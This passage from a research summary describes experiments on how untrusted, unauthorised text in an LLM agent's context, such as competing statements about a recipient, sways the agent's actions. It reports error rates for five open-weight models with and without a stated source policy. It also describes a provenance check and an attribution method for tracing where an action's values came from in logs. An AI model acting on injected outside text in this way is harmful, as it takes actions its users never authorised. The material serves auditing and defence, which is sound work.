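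Invalid evidence sometimes helped. With a minimal prompt, Qwen3-4B gave wrong answers in 2.7% of cases with all the evidence, 27.4% with a valid piece removed, and 27.3% with the invalid pieces removed too. The last two rates are almost equal, yet 2.2% of cases showed the harmful pattern, so removing the invalid evidence must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. One possible reason is that a competing statement can reveal the right answer by ruling it out, as in "cancel the order, don't exchange the items". Most of the errors in this test came from losing the valid evidence.

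*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends rerunning a step under the same policy instead of removing it, because removing it can put the agent in unfamiliar conditions. That risk is smaller in a case like the missing authorisation, since lookups fail and users leave things out in ordinary use.

### Text that matters only in combination

An old address might have no effect beside a directory entry but a large one beside a record of an earlier email. To look for such combinations, the researchers calculated the score v for all 2⁸ = 256 subsets of each task's evidence. For two pieces A and B, the interaction is

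I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

An interaction is zero if the two effects add up. The researchers then measured the share of the largest interactions' total strength that belonged to invalid evidence, and compared it with the share after randomly shuffling the labels. Averaged over prompts with varying amounts of evidence missing, as a Shapley value does, the real share was 2.7 percentage points higher than the shuffled one. Close to the full prompt, it was 0.4 points lower, so invalid evidence does not stand out on this measure when the agent has everything it needs.

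Even the positive result may have little to do with authorisation, because competing values may interact strongly whether or not their sources are authorised. Invalid evidence was involved in slightly less of the interaction strength than other evidence that offered values for the same part of the action.

### Telling the agent which sources count

A developer can try to reduce the influence of unauthorised text by stating the policy in the prompt. Liao and colleagues measured the benefit by repeating the main test without it. These are the error rates with an untrusted competing statement:

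| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.2% | 28.1% |
| All five | 14.9% | 9.5% |

Adding a few sentences of policy removed about a third of the errors, mostly from Mistral and Llama. But errors also fell when the competing statement was trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%, and the models' answers depended on the source label about as often as before. The policy seems to have made the models more likely to keep the original answer regardless of the competing statement's source, without making them much better at telling sources apart.

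All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The score v requires token probabilities that many commercial services don't provide, so the audit provides little evidence about stronger commercial agents.

If outside text must never set a recipient, the application needs a check that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* describes a program that compares each argument with earlier user messages and tool results to find where its value came from. The program treats an important argument as untrusted if its origin is ambiguous.

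### Several right answers about one action

An inspector tracing an agent's past action often has a log of what the agent read and did, but no access to the model. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores each earlier part of the log for its influence on the action, but it is unclear which aspect of the action the scores explain. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. A policy clause requiring the customer's explicit confirmation governed the cancellation, and a message from the customer supplied the reservation number. Each correctly explains a different aspect of the action, but a single ranking has to put one above the other.

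Liu and colleagues make the question part of the input. The answer consists of a source (where the relevant information or rule first took effect) and any later steps that carried it to the action. They built a set of 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs, covering which policy an action was based on, where an argument's value came from, how an earlier failure led to a later action, and what led to an unsafe action.

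Their method uses small open-weight models in place of the agent's own model:

1. Turn the question into an alternative action. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative is to do something that doesn't commit to that number.
2. Show a small model the log and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative. Calculate J, the amount by which it favours the real one, averaged over both orders of the two options.
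3. Calculate how sensitive J is to each token in the log, using gradients. Then multiply this sensitivity a by a factor that depends on R, the token's similarity to the words of the question:

   w = a × exp(R / τ)

A smaller τ gives the question more weight. Each step in the log is scored by adding up w over its tokens and dividing by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't rank highest on length alone. The steps are then ranked by score.

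Three small models each rank the steps. If all three rank the same step first, the method reports it as the source. Otherwise, another small model chooses from the steps that any of them ranked in the top three.

To check whether the ranking follows the question, the researchers kept the log and the action fixed in 40 runs and changed only the question. They scored each ranking 1 if the right source for the original question came first, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on. One of the small models averaged 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about "the source", and 0.36 with a question about a different aspect of the action. The rankings for that last question averaged 0.70 when scored against the right answer to it.

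### Accuracy and cost

Liu and colleagues compared the complete method with larger models that read the whole log and answered directly. The test used 1,041 questions about an agent built on GPT-4.1.

| Method | Correct source | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 36.9 |

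The lead over Claude is modest, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. Claude was slightly better at recovering the later steps. The times aren't fully comparable, because the small models ran on the researchers' own hardware and the larger ones ran as online services. The reduction in computation is clearer against methods that delete parts of the log, which run a model about 41 to 64 times per question. Each small model here needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

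GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers and people checked them, but reviewers flagged 17.6% of them because another source was also plausible. Without the flagged questions, the lead over Claude shrinks from 4.1 percentage points to 2.5.

The overall figures hide large differences between types of question:

| Question | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
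| Which policy was the action based on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this argument's value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

To decide whether an argument rested on authorised evidence, an inspector must know which step first established its value, and the method is weakest on this type of question. In one run, a customer asked a shop's agent to find an address in past orders. Step 12 of the log was an order record with the ZIP code 77242. The agent used that address to update another order at step 17 and the customer's account at step 18. The method identified step 17, rather than step 12, as the source of the ZIP code. Of its wrong sources for this type of question, 73.3% were later repetitions like this one. Step 17 is the agent's own action, so it can't show whether the ZIP code came from the shop's records or from an outsider's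 note.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* offers a possible explanation for the mistake. A step can have almost no direct effect on a decision but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent does in between. Without the order record at step 12, the agent would have had no such address to use at step 17. A gradient calculated on a fixed log misses this indirect effect because it varies step 12 while holding step 17 fixed. When the extra model always chose from the top five of each of the three rankings, accuracy on these questions rose to 51.5%, still well below Claude's.

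Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible record and doesn't establish what happened inside the agent's model. A correct answer therefore shows where a careful reader would say a value entered the log. If the same ZIP code had appeared in both the order record and an outside note, an inspector would have to rerun the agent with a different ZIP code in each place to see which one it used.
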